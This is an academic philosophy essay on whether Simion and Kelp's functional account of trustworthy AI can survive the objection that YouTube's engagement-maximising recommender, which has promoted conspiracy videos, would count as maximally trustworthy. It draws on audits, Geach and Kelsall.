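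More recently, *Auditing the Impact of Cross-Site Web Tracking on YouTube* (Chouaki, Nazir and Siby, 2026) examined whether reading misinformation elsewhere on the web affects what YouTube recommends. The study's bots first watched a sports video on YouTube. On each of five days, some bots visited 20 articles that the fact-checking site PolitiFact had tagged as misinformation, then returned to YouTube's homepage. Some bots used Chrome, which by default lets Google follow users across other sites, and some used Brave, which blocks this.

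In Chrome, but not in Brave, the recommended videos became slightly more similar to claims that PolitiFact had rated false. The increase was 0.0134 in cosine similarity, a measure of how close two texts are in meaning, with a maximum of 1. Chouaki and colleagues describe these results as preliminary, and a video that debunked a false claim could also count as similar to it. The study therefore gives some reason to think that the recommender still responds to an interest in misinformation, even when that interest comes from outside YouTube. It doesn't update the estimate of 3% to 10% by Faddoul and his co-authors.

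### Effect on belief

Recommending conspiracy videos may make people more likely to believe them. Alfano and his co-authors cite psychological research suggesting that people tend to believe things they have come across before. They also describe a man who killed his brother in January 2019, apparently because he believed his brother was a lizard. Over several years, the videos he liked on YouTube had shifted from music and martial arts to far-right politics and conspiracy theories. But the researchers acknowledge that someone this vulnerable might have come to believe the same things without the recommender, and that they could not test this.

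Liu and her co-authors ran four experiments with 8,883 participants to test whether recommendations change political opinions. They built a site that looked like YouTube and filled it with real videos about gun control or the minimum wage. In three of the experiments, participants started with one video and then chose up to four more from the recommendations. For some participants, three of every four recommendations took the same side as the video they had just watched, while for others the recommendations were evenly balanced. In the fourth experiment, the researchers chose the whole sequence, and the videos either stayed equally extreme or became more extreme.

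The slanted recommendations changed which videos people watched and how long they stayed on the site, but had no detectable polarising effect on their attitudes. The lack of a detectable effect is more informative because the video participants started with did have some effect on moderates, so the surveys could evidently pick up at least some changes of opinion. The finding is also relevant to the older version of YouTube that nobody can now audit, because the researchers made their recommendations more slanted than YouTube's own.

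Still, Liu and colleagues don't rule out effects from years of viewing or on a small number of susceptible people, which are the effects critics worry about most. People's views may also be unusually hard to change on the topics they studied. Most Americans have heard both sides on gun control, but someone who comes across a theory about a secret plot may never hear the case against it. Faddoul and his co-authors suggest that one-sided viewing may matter more for conspiracy theories because other media rarely discuss them. This seems plausible, but their audit measured only recommendations, not what viewers believed.

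### What the philosophical argument needs

Carter presents YouTube's recommender as a real example of untrustworthy AI, which goes further than the evidence about the current system. But his objection to the functional account requires only that a system could spread conspiracy theories by fulfilling its function. The invented recommender is nearly such a system. It ranks the pyramid documentary first because the documentary keeps people watching, and we need only add that many viewers come to believe it.

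The invented recommender does harm by working well, so defenders of the functional account can't call the harm a malfunction. If a bug had made it promote conspiracy theories that bored its users, they could call that a malfunction and agree that the system was untrustworthy. The invented recommender is also a clearer example than YouTube's. Since 2019 YouTube has demoted some videos whether or not they hold people's attention, so it is no longer obvious that its recommender's only function is to keep people watching. Even if YouTube never recommended another conspiracy video, defenders of the functional account would still have to say whether a system built purely to maximise watch time was trustworthy.

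## The recommender as a counterexample to the functional account

Carter argues that the functional account makes a recommender maximally trustworthy as long as it fully meets its obligation to keep people watching. Carter puts the objection in a single sentence, but it relies on several premises:

1. The recommender's only function is to keep people watching.
2. An AI has no obligations except those that come from its functions.
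3. An AI is maximally trustworthy if it has the strongest possible disposition to meet its obligations.
4. The recommender has the strongest possible disposition to keep people watching.
5. Therefore, the recommender is maximally trustworthy.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but Carter thinks it is plainly false. He regards YouTube's recommender as a paradigm of untrustworthy AI, so a theory meant to separate trustworthy systems from untrustworthy ones has failed if it ranks this one at the top. Besides the audit of conspiracy videos, he cites Dündar and Ranaivoson's analysis of YouTube's recommendations about climate change, which he takes to show that the system creates misleading filter bubbles that suppress evidence.

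Kelp and Simion restate the judgment behind the objection as the general principle that anything that widely promotes conspiracy theories is not trustworthy at all. This principle is stronger than Carter needs, and it is probably false. A printing press that prints a million pamphlets for a conspiracy theory helps promote it, but few people would call the press untrustworthy. The recommender may seem worse because it selects what people see, while the press prints whatever its owner gives it.

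Carter needs only the weaker judgment that the recommender is not maximally trustworthy. Someone could accept this and still think it fairly trustworthy, because most of its recommendations are harmless. Simion and Kelp can't avoid the conclusion that it is maximally trustworthy by saying that the standard for counting as trustworthy is higher in some conversations than in others, because a maximally trustworthy system meets even the highest standard.

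No real recommender has the strongest possible disposition to keep people watching, but the objection still applies to real systems because trustworthiness comes in degrees. Suppose engineers found that a few more conspiracy videos each week kept viewers watching more reliably. On the functional account, adding those videos would make the recommender more trustworthy to do its job, and its obligations come only from that job.

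Neither Carter nor Nyrup challenges the third premise, so the dispute is about what the recommender's functions are and whether all its obligations come from them.

Choi doubts that functions create obligations. He imagines that a bioengineer creates a human being whose mind is set on navigating vehicles, and that she survives because she is good at it. Her maker's intentions and her own history both suggest that navigating is her function, but Choi thinks she has no obligation to navigate. He thinks the AI in a GPS is in a similar position. If he is right, a recommender has no obligation to keep people watching, and doing so can't make it trustworthy under the functional account.

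Choi considers some replies on Simion and Kelp's behalf. One is that a navigation AI may have a positive attitude towards navigating well, but this would show only that it is rational for the AI to navigate, not that it is obliged to. Another is that a robot may have to protect its own existence, as in Isaac Asimov's stories, and can do so only by working well. But someone would then have to explain why it must protect its existence, and an AI that would survive even if it worked badly would still have no obligation to do its job.

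Simion and Kelp could answer that they meant a different kind of obligation from the one the woman lacks. If she loses her sense of direction, she navigates badly, much as a weak heart pumps badly, without doing anything wrong. This is a fair answer to Choi, but it makes the recommender harder to explain. If the recommender is obliged to keep people watching only in the sense that a heart is obliged to pump, it is unclear why meeting that obligation should make it worthy of anyone's trust.

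### Carter's dilemma

Carter grants that functions create obligations and asks which functions matter for trustworthiness. A cancer detector and FaceNet, a system that identifies faces in images, both have what he calls a representational function, because their job is to represent the world accurately.

Many other systems have practical functions, meaning their job is to bring something about. Google DeepMind's AlphaCode writes programs that solve problems in coding competitions. Its developers optimise it to produce useful code, and it continues to exist because it succeeds at this. According to Carter, a detector succeeds when its output matches the world, while AlphaCode succeeds when it changes something in the world to match a goal. Some systems do both. DeepMind has been developing an AI that interacts with people in a simulated three-dimensional world, where it has to recognise cues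 in their behaviour and move objects around.

Carter classifies YouTube's recommender as practical. Its most accurate choice might be a video similar to those the user has already watched, but if another video is more likely to keep the user watching, the system recommends that one.

Simion and Kelp therefore have to decide whether practical functions count. The table shows what follows for four of these systems, assuming each does its job well.

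| System | What developers optimise it for | If every function counts | If only representational functions count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer detector | Accurate diagnosis | Trustworthy | Trustworthy |
| FaceNet | Accurate identification of faces | Trustworthy | Trustworthy |
| AlphaCode | Useful programs | Trustworthy | Not trustworthy |
| YouTube's recommender | Time spent watching | Trustworthy | Not trustworthy |

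The recommender qualifies as trustworthy if every function counts. If only representational functions count, it fails, but so does AlphaCode, which seems unobjectionable. Carter finds this restriction more plausible, but he worries that purely representational functions are unusual in AI, so only a minority of systems could qualify as trustworthy. He can't see what in the functional account would separate AlphaCode from the recommender.

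Kelp and Simion agree that the account shouldn't exclude AlphaCode. They let every function count and defend the result that the recommender is maximally trustworthy when it comes to keeping people watching.

They were right to reject the restriction, which has problems beyond AlphaCode. One is that it doesn't clearly make the recommender untrustworthy. If practical functions create no relevant obligations, a recommender with only a practical function has none to breach. Kelp and Simion therefore describe such systems as neither trustworthy nor untrustworthy, which is Ryan's view of all AI. But Carter wants to call the recommender untrustworthy, which requires an obligation that it fails to meet.

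The restriction might not exclude the recommender. YouTube's 2016 system ranked videos by estimating how long a user would watch each one, and its engineers trained it to make those estimates accurate. This looks as representational as estimating whether a scan shows a tumour. Carter could reply that accurate estimates of watch time are only a means to keeping people watching. But accurate diagnoses are also a means, because hospitals use them to treat patients. The detector and the recommender may differ mainly in whom their accuracy helps.

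### Systems that work against the people who trust them

Nyrup's version of the objection is about whom a system helps, and it covers more than conspiracy theories. Recommenders arrange social media feeds, pick the next song or video and suggest products in online shops. Companies design them to increase engagement or sales, which they do by analysing huge amounts of data on users' behaviour to find whatever produces the desired response. Their success at this is a large part of why TikTok, YouTube and Amazon have succeeded, and so of why recommenders continue to exist. Increasing engagement and sales is therefore both their design function and their etiological function. Simion and Kelp could say that the flawed cancer detector's etiological function overrode its bad design, but they can't say the same of recommenders, because the two functions agree.

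Nyrup finds the way recommenders fulfil this function troubling because they can encourage addictive viewing, exploit strong negative emotions and drive polarisation, including by gradually leading users to more extreme content. Audits of YouTube since 2019 give little support to the claim about increasingly extreme content. But the claim about addictive viewing doesn't depend on those audits, or on anyone believing anything false. The objection also applies to a recommender that keeps someone up until three every morning with accurate videos about woodworking, so requiring recommenders to show only accurate videos would not be enough to answer it.

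Nyrup calls accepting that these systems are trustworthy a "non-starter" because they are exactly what leads people to call for trustworthy AI. This is awkward for Simion and Kelp, who present their account partly as an explanation of the lists of requirements that policymakers and companies have drawn up. The European Commission's expert group, for example, lists seven requirements for trustworthy AI, including societal and environmental well-being. Simion and Kelp object that such lists don't explain why one property belongs on them and another doesn't. They propose that a property belongs there if it helps an AI meet the obligations that come from its functions.

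This allows the requirements to vary from one type of AI to another. Simion and Kelp say that a diagnostic system need not be very explainable to patients, since most patients would understand little of a complicated diagnosis even if it were explained at length. By the same reasoning, a recommender need not promote the well-being of society if that is not part of its job. This is consistent, but it exempts a type of system that policymakers would surely want the requirement to cover.

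Nyrup also gives a reason for caution about relying on what policymakers say. He suspects that people who design and regulate AI often use "trustworthy" in a moralised sense, meaning that they want people to trust AI when, and only when, doing so would be morally good. In a merely instrumental sense, a sword can be a trustworthy tool for terrible deeds. If policymakers use the word in the moralised sense, an account of the instrumental sense could be correct even if it classifies recommenders differently than they do. Simion and Kelp could use this defence, but they would have to give up part of their claim to explain the policy lists.

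Nyrup thinks Simion and Kelp go wrong by generalising from simple tools. Knives continue to exist because cutting helps the people who use them, who are also the people who need to trust them. Users can therefore normally trust a properly working knife safely. But companies and governments also make technologies whose functions work against the interests of the people who would trust them. Nyrup's examples include AI that targets vulnerable people with adverts for gambling sites or worthless degrees, and AI that harvests sensitive data. When such a system works properly, trusting it can leave people worse off. He asks why users should trust technologies "whose function is to exploit their trust".

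An anonymous reviewer suggested to Nyrup that even a knife might work against its users, if its design made it hurt anyone who handled it unsafely. Nyrup is inclined to say that this knife either remains trustworthy, because it discourages still more dangerous handling, or doesn't work well. He adds that if the functional account fails for knives as well, that is a further reason to doubt the account.

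This diagnosis explains why AlphaCode can belong with the cancer detector even though only the detector has a representational function, which Carter's distinction could not explain. The relevant difference is between serving users and exploiting them. AlphaCode works on the problem its user gives it, so when it does its job well the user gets what they wanted. A recommender that keeps someone watching until three in the morning does its job well at that person's expense.

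Still, a function contrary to someone's interests isn't enough to make a system untrustworthy. A speed camera works against drivers who would rather not pay fines, but if it measures speed accurately, even a driver it has caught might admit that it is a trustworthy camera. The system in Nyrup's gambling example seems objectionable because it succeeds by getting people to rely on it in a way that harms them, whereas a speed camera doesn't need drivers to rely on it.

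Recommenders are harder to classify than either of these. Viewers often enjoy what a recommender picks, so its function is only partly opposed to their interests. Advertisers can depend on it to deliver an audience. One could say the system is trustworthy for advertisers but not for viewers, which would capture much of what Nyrup has in mind. Simion and Kelp's definition doesn't allow for this difference, because it mentions the system, its obligations and the action, but not the person deciding whether to trust the system.

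### Avoiding harm as a function

The simplest defence of the functional account is to deny that keeping people watching is the recommender's only function. If avoiding harm were also one of its functions, a recommender that spread conspiracy theories would be malfunctioning, so it would no longer count as maximally trustworthy on that account.

One could defend the functional account by counting harm avoidance as a design function, since many designers want their systems to avoid harm. Nyrup replies that other designers have no such aim, and their systems would still count as trustworthy. He also compares two recommenders to argue that this defence can rate a system whose designers tried to avoid harm as less trustworthy than one whose designers did not.

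An etiological function looks more promising because it doesn't depend on the designers' motives. Simion and Kelp say that AIs should be safe, just and beneficent to the extent that this is part of working in the way that helps explain why they continue to exist. People might be more willing to use and accept systems that don't polarise them or treat them unfairly. If so, recommenders that avoid harm would tend to survive, and avoiding harm would help explain why recommenders still exist.

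Nyrup doubts that this is true. Widespread worry about polarisation and biased algorithms is recent, and he considers it an open question whether it has significantly slowed the spread of AI. YouTube's history gives this doubt some support, since its recommender was evidently surviving well enough in late 2018, when, according to Faddoul and his co-authors, conspiracy videos were most common. YouTube's later decision to demote some of these videos might by now help explain why it has kept its recommender. But that would give the obligation only to systems with a similar history, and a company that never faced such pressure could go on running a recommender that had no such obligation.

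It is also unclear whether avoiding harm can be an etiological function. Knives would have disappeared long ago if they had regularly exploded in people's hands, but it would be odd to say that a knife has the function of not exploding. It would then have countless functions, one for every disaster that would have put people off knives. Simion and Kelp could say instead that safety is part of the normal way of cutting. That seems reasonable, since an exploding knife is a poor tool for cutting. It helps less with the recommender, because its conspiracy videos are effective at keeping people watching.

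Nyrup also objects that the defence is circular. A theory of trustworthiness should explain when an AI is a good candidate for trust. If avoiding harm is a function because people trust harmless systems, then the theory explains what deserves trust in terms of what people already trust.

Strictly speaking, a defender can avoid the circularity, because trust is a psychological attitude, and a historical explanation can mention people's trust without assuming that the systems they trusted deserved it. The explanation might not involve trust at all, if people gave up harmful recommenders because they were tired of losing sleep. But when a system's survival does depend on trust, Nyrup is right that the order of explanation is wrong, because people want to know whether a system is trustworthy so that they can decide whether to trust it.

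He also asks what would follow if a type of AI survived because it convinced users that it was unbiased, whether or not it was. Suppose a company puts a note under each video saying that its system has checked the facts, and these notes keep worried users from leaving. The notes would then help explain why the system survives, even if nobody had checked anything. There would be as much reason to call reassuring people one of its functions as avoiding harm, and the system might count as more trustworthy the better it reassured them. This problem is more serious than the circularity because it remains even if the historical explanation is entirely correct.

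### Whose benefit counts

A thing has an etiological function only if earlier things of the same type brought a benefit, but the definition doesn't specify who must benefit. In Simion and Kelp's examples of hearts, knives and assertions, the benefit goes to the people the thing serves, whereas keeping people watching mainly benefits YouTube. A defender of the account could therefore require that the user benefit, and deny that keeping people watching is the recommender's etiological function.

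Kelp and Simion's earlier work on assertion offers some support for this move. Greco (2023), reviewing their book *Sharing Knowledge*, describes what they call a simple economic system, with a producer, a product, a consumer and a return. In a café, baristas produce espresso, customers drink it and the café gets paid. The espresso's etiological function is to give customers a pleasant taste. The payment counts only as the return, even though the café would presumably stop making espresso without it.

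Applied to YouTube, this suggests that the company produces recommendations, viewers consume them, and the company gets viewers' watch time in return. That watch time would correspond to the payment for the espresso. The recommender's etiological function would be to provide whatever viewers get out of its recommendations, such as entertainment. Neither Carter nor Nyrup considers this reply, and the analysis here is the author's own.

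One difficulty is that YouTube also does business with advertisers. In that exchange, the product is viewers' attention, the advertisers are the consumers and the return is money. Keeping people watching benefits the advertisers, so it would again be the recommender's function. A defender of the functional account has to explain why the viewers' benefit matters and the advertisers' doesn't. The natural answer is that the viewers are the ones deciding whether to trust the recommendations, but this depends on who is doing the trusting, which the account doesn't mention.

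Even if a defender can justify counting only benefits to viewers, the recommender still has its design function, because its engineers intended it to keep people watching. An etiological norm can override a design norm only when the two conflict. If the recommender has never benefited viewers in a way that helps explain its survival, it has no etiological function, and so no etiological norm that could conflict with its design norm. Its only obligation is then to keep people watching, which it does perfectly, so on the functional account it is maximally trustworthy.

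If the recommender has the etiological function of entertaining viewers, the reply has some force. In the invented example, the comedy clip ranked above the pyramid documentary when the ranking counted only the minutes viewers were glad to have spent. A recommender that still put the documentary first would follow its design but breach its etiological obligation, so it would fall short of the maximum. The same might be true of one that kept people up watching videos they later regretted.

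But this result depends on viewers being glad of only 30% of the time they spent on the documentary. If they were glad of 60%, the documentary would score 0.60 against the clip's 0.36 and win on both measures. The design norm and the etiological norm would then agree, and the recommender would again be maximally trustworthy. Counting only benefits to viewers therefore helps least with the conspiracy theories that people find most convincing, since believers are likely to be glad they watched.

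A defender could reply that viewers benefit only from what is really good for them, such as true beliefs, not from whatever they are glad to have watched. But an etiological function depends on its history, so recommenders would have to survive partly because they have given viewers true beliefs. This might be plausible for a service that recommends scientific papers, but it is much less plausible for one that people use mainly for music and comedy. If the defender drops the historical requirement and says that a recommender ought to inform people simply because that would be good for them, the obligation no longer comes from an etiological function.

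The remaining option is to stop counting design functions. A recommender that had never benefited its viewers would then have no obligations, so it would be neither trustworthy nor untrustworthy. But the same would be true of the first system of any new kind, such as AlphaCode on the day DeepMind finished it, unless it inherited a function from an older type.

Greco gives a further reason to keep design functions. He argues against Kelp and Simion's account of assertion that assertions have intended functions as well as etiological ones, and that fulfilling the intended function plausibly helps make an assertion good. This seems at least as plausible for recommenders, since engineers build them for a purpose.

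## The trustworthy gang member and the untrustworthy person

Kelp and Simion accept much of the objection. They reply that their account is primarily about trustworthiness to phi, that is, to do a particular thing, and they think a theory should imply that a recommender can be maximally trustworthy to keep people watching. This seems right, since people who worry about recommenders don't worry that these systems will fail to hold viewers' attention.

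They add that the recommender isn't trustworthy when it comes to preventing conspiracy theorising or doing the morally right thing. It has neither function, so it has no obligation to do either, and "trivially" it isn't disposed to comply with those norms. This looks like a concession to Carter, though plenty of harmless things also lack these functions.

Finally, Kelp and Simion consider a critic who accepts all this but denies that the recommender is maximally trustworthy simpliciter, or without qualification. They admit that their account seems to imply that it is, since the recommender may well be maximally disposed to meet all its obligations. They reply that if the account is to cover more than trustworthiness to do a particular thing, its natural target is the attributive form, which names a role, as in "trustworthy gang member". If a gang's boss orders a killing, a member's disposition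 to carry it out swiftly counts towards his being a trustworthy gang member, even though murder is much worse than promoting conspiracy theories. They say the same goes for trustworthy AI.

The example shows that we can call someone trustworthy in a role without approving of them. A boss deciding which gang member to send has a practical question, and telling him that they are all murderers wouldn't help him answer it. It is less clear whether the critic was asking about roles, and whether a recommender is enough like a gangster for the comparison to hold.

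### Geach's distinction

Simion and Kelp refer readers to a 1956 paper by the philosopher Peter Geach for the difference between attributive and predicative ascriptions. "Blue" is predicative. A blue car is a car and is blue, and if it is also a birthday present, it is a blue birthday present. "Small" is attributive, because what counts as small depends on the noun. A small elephant is an animal but not a small animal. Geach thought that "good" works like "small", so nothing is simply good without being a good something, and someone can be a good burglar without being a good person.

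"Trustworthy" seems to work the same way. If the gang member also looks after his sister's children, his being a trustworthy gang member doesn't show that he is a trustworthy babysitter. The noun indicates which of his obligations to consider, much as "elephant" indicates which animals to compare.

Simion and Kelp use Geach's labels for two kinds of sentence, but they make a weaker claim about "trustworthy" than he made about "good". They allow that "George is trustworthy", which names no role, can be true as it stands. Their 2023 paper gives a rule for such sentences about machines. Where x is an AI, "x is trustworthy" is true in a context if and only if x comes close enough to maximal trustworthiness to phi, for all phi, to pass a threshold that the context determines. In the conclusion, they claim to explain how context sets this threshold for both forms. So when they tell Carter that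 the natural target is the attributive form, they are retreating from an earlier claim, and his objection fits the rule they published.

Kelp and Simion cite the title of the original paper, *Trustworthy artificial intelligence*, in support of the narrower target, because a noun follows the adjective there. But "artificial intelligence" doesn't name a role as "babysitter" does. Babysitters watch and feed children, whereas AI systems read scans, drive cars, write programs and choose videos, and they share no set of required actions. A listener therefore has to know what the speakers care about to know what "trustworthy AI" requires, and the same is true, on the account, of sentences that name no role. "Trustworthy recommender" would suit the reply better, since a recommender at least has a recognisable job.

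### How context sets the standard

Context determines which actions count (breadth) and how strong the disposition must be for each (depth), so the same sentence about the same person can be true in one conversation and false in another.

Suppose, to invent some figures, that George watches the children properly on 99 evenings out of 100, feeds them on 96 and arrives on time on 80. One couple has a train to catch and wants him to do each of the three on at least 95 evenings out of 100, so in their conversation George isn't a trustworthy babysitter. Another couple works from home and doesn't mind when he arrives. They apply the same standard only to watching and feeding, so in their conversation he is trustworthy. The couples don't contradict each other, because they are judging George on different sets of tasks.

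Simion and Kelp also allow a context to supply several alternative sets of actions, so people can qualify as trustworthy in different ways. One babysitter might be trustworthy because the parents can count on her to cook and help with homework, and another because they can count on him to take the children to the park and bring them home safely. Each has to be good enough at everything in one set, but doesn't have to be good at the other.

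This flexibility lets the account handle the gang member even when nobody mentions his role. "He is trustworthy" can be true when the boss says it, because the boss wants to know whether he follows orders and keeps quiet under police questioning. It can be false when a victim's sister says it, because she wants to know whether he can be counted on not to hurt people. Kelp and Simion therefore didn't need to resort to the attributive form to explain his case.

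### The gang member as a person

The sister's judgment can be correct because the gang member has obligations besides those of his gang. The gang requires him to kill when the boss says so, which morality forbids. We can call him a trustworthy gang member, and this is much easier to accept because we can also call him an untrustworthy person.

The second judgment, that the gang member is an untrustworthy person, has no equivalent for the recommender, because on the functional account it has no further obligations to breach. The analogy supports calling it a trustworthy recommender, but the gang member seemed an acceptable example partly because everyone could still condemn him. Kelp and Simion say that the comparison holds "mutatis mutandis" (with the necessary changes), and one of those changes is to remove all of the man's moral obligations.

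They could reply that machines differ from people in this respect. A recommender isn't a person, so it can't be an untrustworthy one, and any complaint should be about whoever runs it. That may be right if moral norms don't bind machines, but the example of the gang member can't help show that they don't, because moral norms certainly bind him.

Many people would also deny that the gang member has any obligation to kill, because they think nobody can be obliged to commit murder, whatever he has promised his boss. If they are right, carrying out the order fulfils no obligation, and on Simion and Kelp's account, being ready to do it can't make him trustworthy in any role. To avoid this, Simion and Kelp need a gang's rules to create obligations in some thin sense, like the sense in which a heart ought to pump blood. They can say this, but it makes their position on AI harder to defend. If a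 gang's rules are enough to create obligations for its members, it is not obvious why only functions should create them for a machine.

### Duties a system doesn't have

The remaining claim is that the recommender isn't trustworthy to prevent conspiracy theorising because it has no obligation to prevent it. The definitions don't settle how trustworthy something is to phi when it has no obligation to phi. The example and analysis that follow are the author's own.

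Suppose we estimate the strength of a disposition by dividing the number of times a system met an obligation by the number of times it had one. A hypothetical recommender that should keep viewers watching on 1,000 evenings and does so on 970 scores 97%. It has never had an obligation to protect anyone from conspiracy theories, so its score for that is 0 ÷ 0, which is undefined. We could treat this as 0%, counting the missing duty as failed, or as 100%, because a system with no obligations has breached none. We could also leave it out, as a school leaves chemistry out of a pupil's average if she doesn't take chemistry.

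An advertiser and a parent each ask whether the recommender is trustworthy, and both want at least 95%. The advertiser cares only whether viewers will keep watching, while the parent cares only whether the system will protect her son from conspiracy theories. For comparison, the parent asks the same question about her kettle, which boils water perfectly and has no obligations concerning conspiracy theories.

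| How a missing duty counts | Recommender, for the advertiser | Recommender, for the parent | Kettle, for the parent |
|---|---|---|---|
| As failed | Trustworthy | Not trustworthy | Not trustworthy |
| As trivially met | Trustworthy | Trustworthy | Trustworthy |
| Not at all | Trustworthy | Neither | Neither |

The advertiser gets the same answer every time because the recommender does have the obligation he cares about. The parent gets three different answers.

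Treating a duty that something doesn't have as one it fails to meet fits Kelp and Simion's remark that the recommender "trivially" isn't disposed to comply. It also gives them a better reply to Carter than the one they made. They could have kept the predicative form and said that "the recommender is trustworthy" is false whenever the speakers care about misinformation. But the kettle then fails to the same degree. In the parent's conversation, "the kettle is trustworthy" would be false for a reason unrelated to how the kettle works.

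This may be harmless. If "not trustworthy" means only that something lacks a certain quality, it seems true that a kettle isn't trustworthy to protect children from conspiracy theories, or to collect them from school. But then the recommender's lack of that quality is equally harmless, and Kelp and Simion have conceded nothing. They also can't dismiss the example by saying that nobody trusts kettles, because they think that people trust their cars. Many other philosophers would say that about kettles, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports they do about chairs and the weather.

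Counting duties that something doesn't have as trivially met agrees with ordinary logic, in which someone with no debts has paid all of them. But it would also make the kettle maximally trustworthy to keep secrets and perform surgery. Simion and Kelp can hardly accept this, because they objected to Hawley that taking on no commitments, and so breaking none, isn't enough to make a self-driving car trustworthy.

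Leaving missing duties out is more sensible, and Kelp and Simion do this elsewhere in the same reply. That is why they say AlphaCode would be neither trustworthy nor untrustworthy if only representational functions counted. They do so again when they admit that the recommender may be maximally trustworthy simpliciter, since they consider only "the obligations it has".

Leaving duties out causes a problem when someone cares about more than one thing. Suppose the parent also wants the recommender to keep her son occupied on a long train journey. The missing duty isn't counted, which leaves only the 97% for keeping him watching. "The recommender is trustworthy" is now true in her conversation, although what worries her most has had no effect on the result. A defender could say that the sentence is true but misleading, and that a careful speaker would warn her not to count on the system for anything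 else. This is a reasonable answer as far as her decision goes, since she can know that she should choose the videos herself without knowing whether the recommender breaches an obligation. But Carter wanted to say that the system was untrustworthy, and none of the three ways of counting makes it untrustworthy without making the kettle untrustworthy too.

It is strange that the recommender and the kettle get the same answers, because the recommender shows conspiracy videos to a great many people and the kettle shows them to nobody. The parent's answers depend only on whether an obligation exists, so even a recommender that happened never to show a conspiracy video would get the same answers in the table. Kelp and Simion make this problem harder to notice by discussing whether the recommender prevents conspiracy theorising, which few people would expect of it. Carter's complaint was that the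 recommender promotes it. An obligation not to promote conspiracy theories would distinguish the recommender from the kettle, since the recommender would keep breaching it and the kettle never could. But the functional account can include that obligation only if it is part of the recommender's function.

### Trust between villains

The gang member would be a poor example if trustworthiness had a moral requirement, since he presumably couldn't meet it. Philosophers disagree about whether it has one. Shemmer (2024), in *The Difficult Choices of Trustworthy People*, lists among the disputed questions whether a trusted person must have a particular motive or need only reliably intend to keep her obligations or commitments. Baier and Potter give moralised accounts, based on goodwill and virtue respectively, while Hawley's account is based on commitments and Kelp and Simion's on obligations. According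 to *Beyond the algorithm*, a recent discussion of trustworthy AI, Kelp and Simion's general account holds that goodwill enhances trustworthiness but isn't necessary for it.

Kelsall (2022), in *'Trusting-to' and 'Trusting-as'*, discusses Renfield, Count Dracula's servant in Bram Stoker's novel, who is much like the gang member. Renfield obeys because he fears his master and wants to live forever, and in Kelsall's version nothing could overcome these motives. Van Helsing, a faithful friend to Mina and Jonathan Harker, will nearly always stand by them but might not in some unlikely situation. If trustworthiness were only reliability, Renfield would be more trustworthy than Van Helsing, which sounds wrong. On a goodwill account, this problem doesn't arise, because Renfield isn't trustworthy.

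Kelsall thinks this goes too far. In the novel, Dracula kills Renfield for failing him. Kelsall argues that Renfield did betray Dracula, even if letting him down was morally right, because Renfield had led him to depend on his loyalty. He concludes that trust and trustworthiness operate independently of morality.

Kelsall also imagines that Van Helsing has vowed to protect both Harkers but can save only one, and rightly saves Mina. Kelsall thinks Jonathan could justifiably complain of betrayal. This example is less convincing, because Van Helsing couldn't have kept both promises and so seems to have let Jonathan down without betraying him. The Renfield case is better evidence, since most people understand what a criminal means when he calls an accomplice untrustworthy, and they don't think he is calling the accomplice a bad man.

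It feels odd to call Renfield more trustworthy than Van Helsing. That needs explaining, and the moralised view can still explain it. Kelsall's own explanation starts from the example of a false friend. Charlie keeps John's secret, as he promised, but only because John is rich and well connected. John is hurt when he finds out why. He can still trust Charlie to keep the secret, but Charlie isn't trustworthy as a friend, because friends are supposed to act out of goodwill. Similarly, Renfield is the more trustworthy of the two within his own role, but he could never be a trustworthy friend, which Kelsall thinks is a finer thing to be than a trustworthy minion.

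This seems the better explanation, because it accounts for John's disappointment without requiring goodwill in every case of trust. In another of Kelsall's examples, a beggar can trust a devout Christian who has vowed to help him, even though he knows that she acts from duty and has no particular goodwill towards him. But this explanation raises a question for Simion and Kelp, who define a trustworthy babysitter or physician by a set of actions, because Charlie may do everything a friend should do and still not be a trustworthy friend. They could answer that friends are obliged to act for the right reasons. Their general account allows this because it doesn't restrict people's obligations to outward behaviour.

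The gang member case is also in some tension with what Simion and Kelp say about when to trust. In 2023 they wrote that, presumably, we should trust someone to do something when they are trustworthy to do it. But the boss surely shouldn't trust anyone to commit murder. In a later reply, they deny that trustworthiness makes trust permissible. They imagine a joker who plants evidence that a perfectly trustworthy person is untrustworthy, so that nobody who sees only that evidence may trust the victim. But the boss has excellent evidence about his man, and the problem is the killing. They would do better to say that trustworthiness makes trust well placed, and that well-placed trust can serve a terrible purpose.

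On the whole, the non-moralised view handles the gang member better, and doing harm isn't enough to make a system untrustworthy. However, Renfield's case shows that someone can be trustworthy to his master while doing terrible things to people who never relied on him, whereas the viewers who see conspiracy videos do rely on the recommender.

### Trustworthy as what?

Kelsall calls trusting someone to do something "trusting-to", and argues that it always involves "trusting-as", which refers to the relationship between the two people. In full, x trusts y to phi, as a psi, where "phi" stands for an action and "psi" for a role such as friend, doctor or servant. He thinks this holds even when anonymous players in an experiment decide whether to cooperate for money, because they trust each other, or don't, as strangers.

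Onora O'Neill, another philosopher of trust, argues that we should judge people trustworthy for particular tasks and never in general, according to *'You have to put a lot of trust in me'*, a paper on mental health apps. A physician may be trustworthy at giving injections but not at repairing cars. If O'Neill is right, "the recommender is trustworthy" is incomplete without naming the task.

Kelp and Simion's best defence may be that the sentence is true if we complete it with "to keep people watching", and that Carter finds it absurd because he completes it differently, perhaps with "to tell people about the world". Two people who complete it differently don't disagree about the machine. This defence would require Kelp and Simion to give up their rule for "x is trustworthy", or at least treat it as a rule for an abbreviation, but they have already moved in that direction.

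The defence is weaker for people than for machines. When someone says outside any particular context that George is trustworthy, we naturally take this to be about him as a person, covering promises, secrets, money and whatever else he owes to others. The gang member fails by that standard even if he is superb at his job. So a role that is left unstated can be broad, and for people it often includes morality.

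Specifying a task doesn't exclude moral standards either. *'You have to put a lot of trust in me'* explains that O'Neill's criteria for trustworthiness at a task are honesty, competence and reliability. A physician who gives injections perfectly but lies about what is in them is not trustworthy to give injections. Someone could therefore agree that the recommender is trustworthy only in some particular respect and still think that the respect viewers care about involves standards other than keeping them in front of the screen.

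Kelsall's framework also includes the person doing the trusting, whom the functional account leaves out. Suppose the gang's boss orders the same member to befriend a widow and empty her savings account, and he does so swiftly. The boss trusted him as a gang member and has no complaint, but the widow trusted him as a friend, and he was an untrustworthy one. Her case is closer to the viewers' than the killing is, because the scheme works only if she relies on him.

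Kelsall writes about trust between people, and on the commitment account he uses to illustrate his view, nobody can trust an inanimate object. But if machines can be trustworthy, as Carter, Kelp and Simion all assume, the same distinction should apply to them. YouTube can trust its recommender as a means of holding attention, while a viewer may trust it as a guide to what is worth watching. The recommender holds attention very well, but a viewer who has spent a month watching videos about pyramids and aliens has some reason to complain that it is a poor guide.

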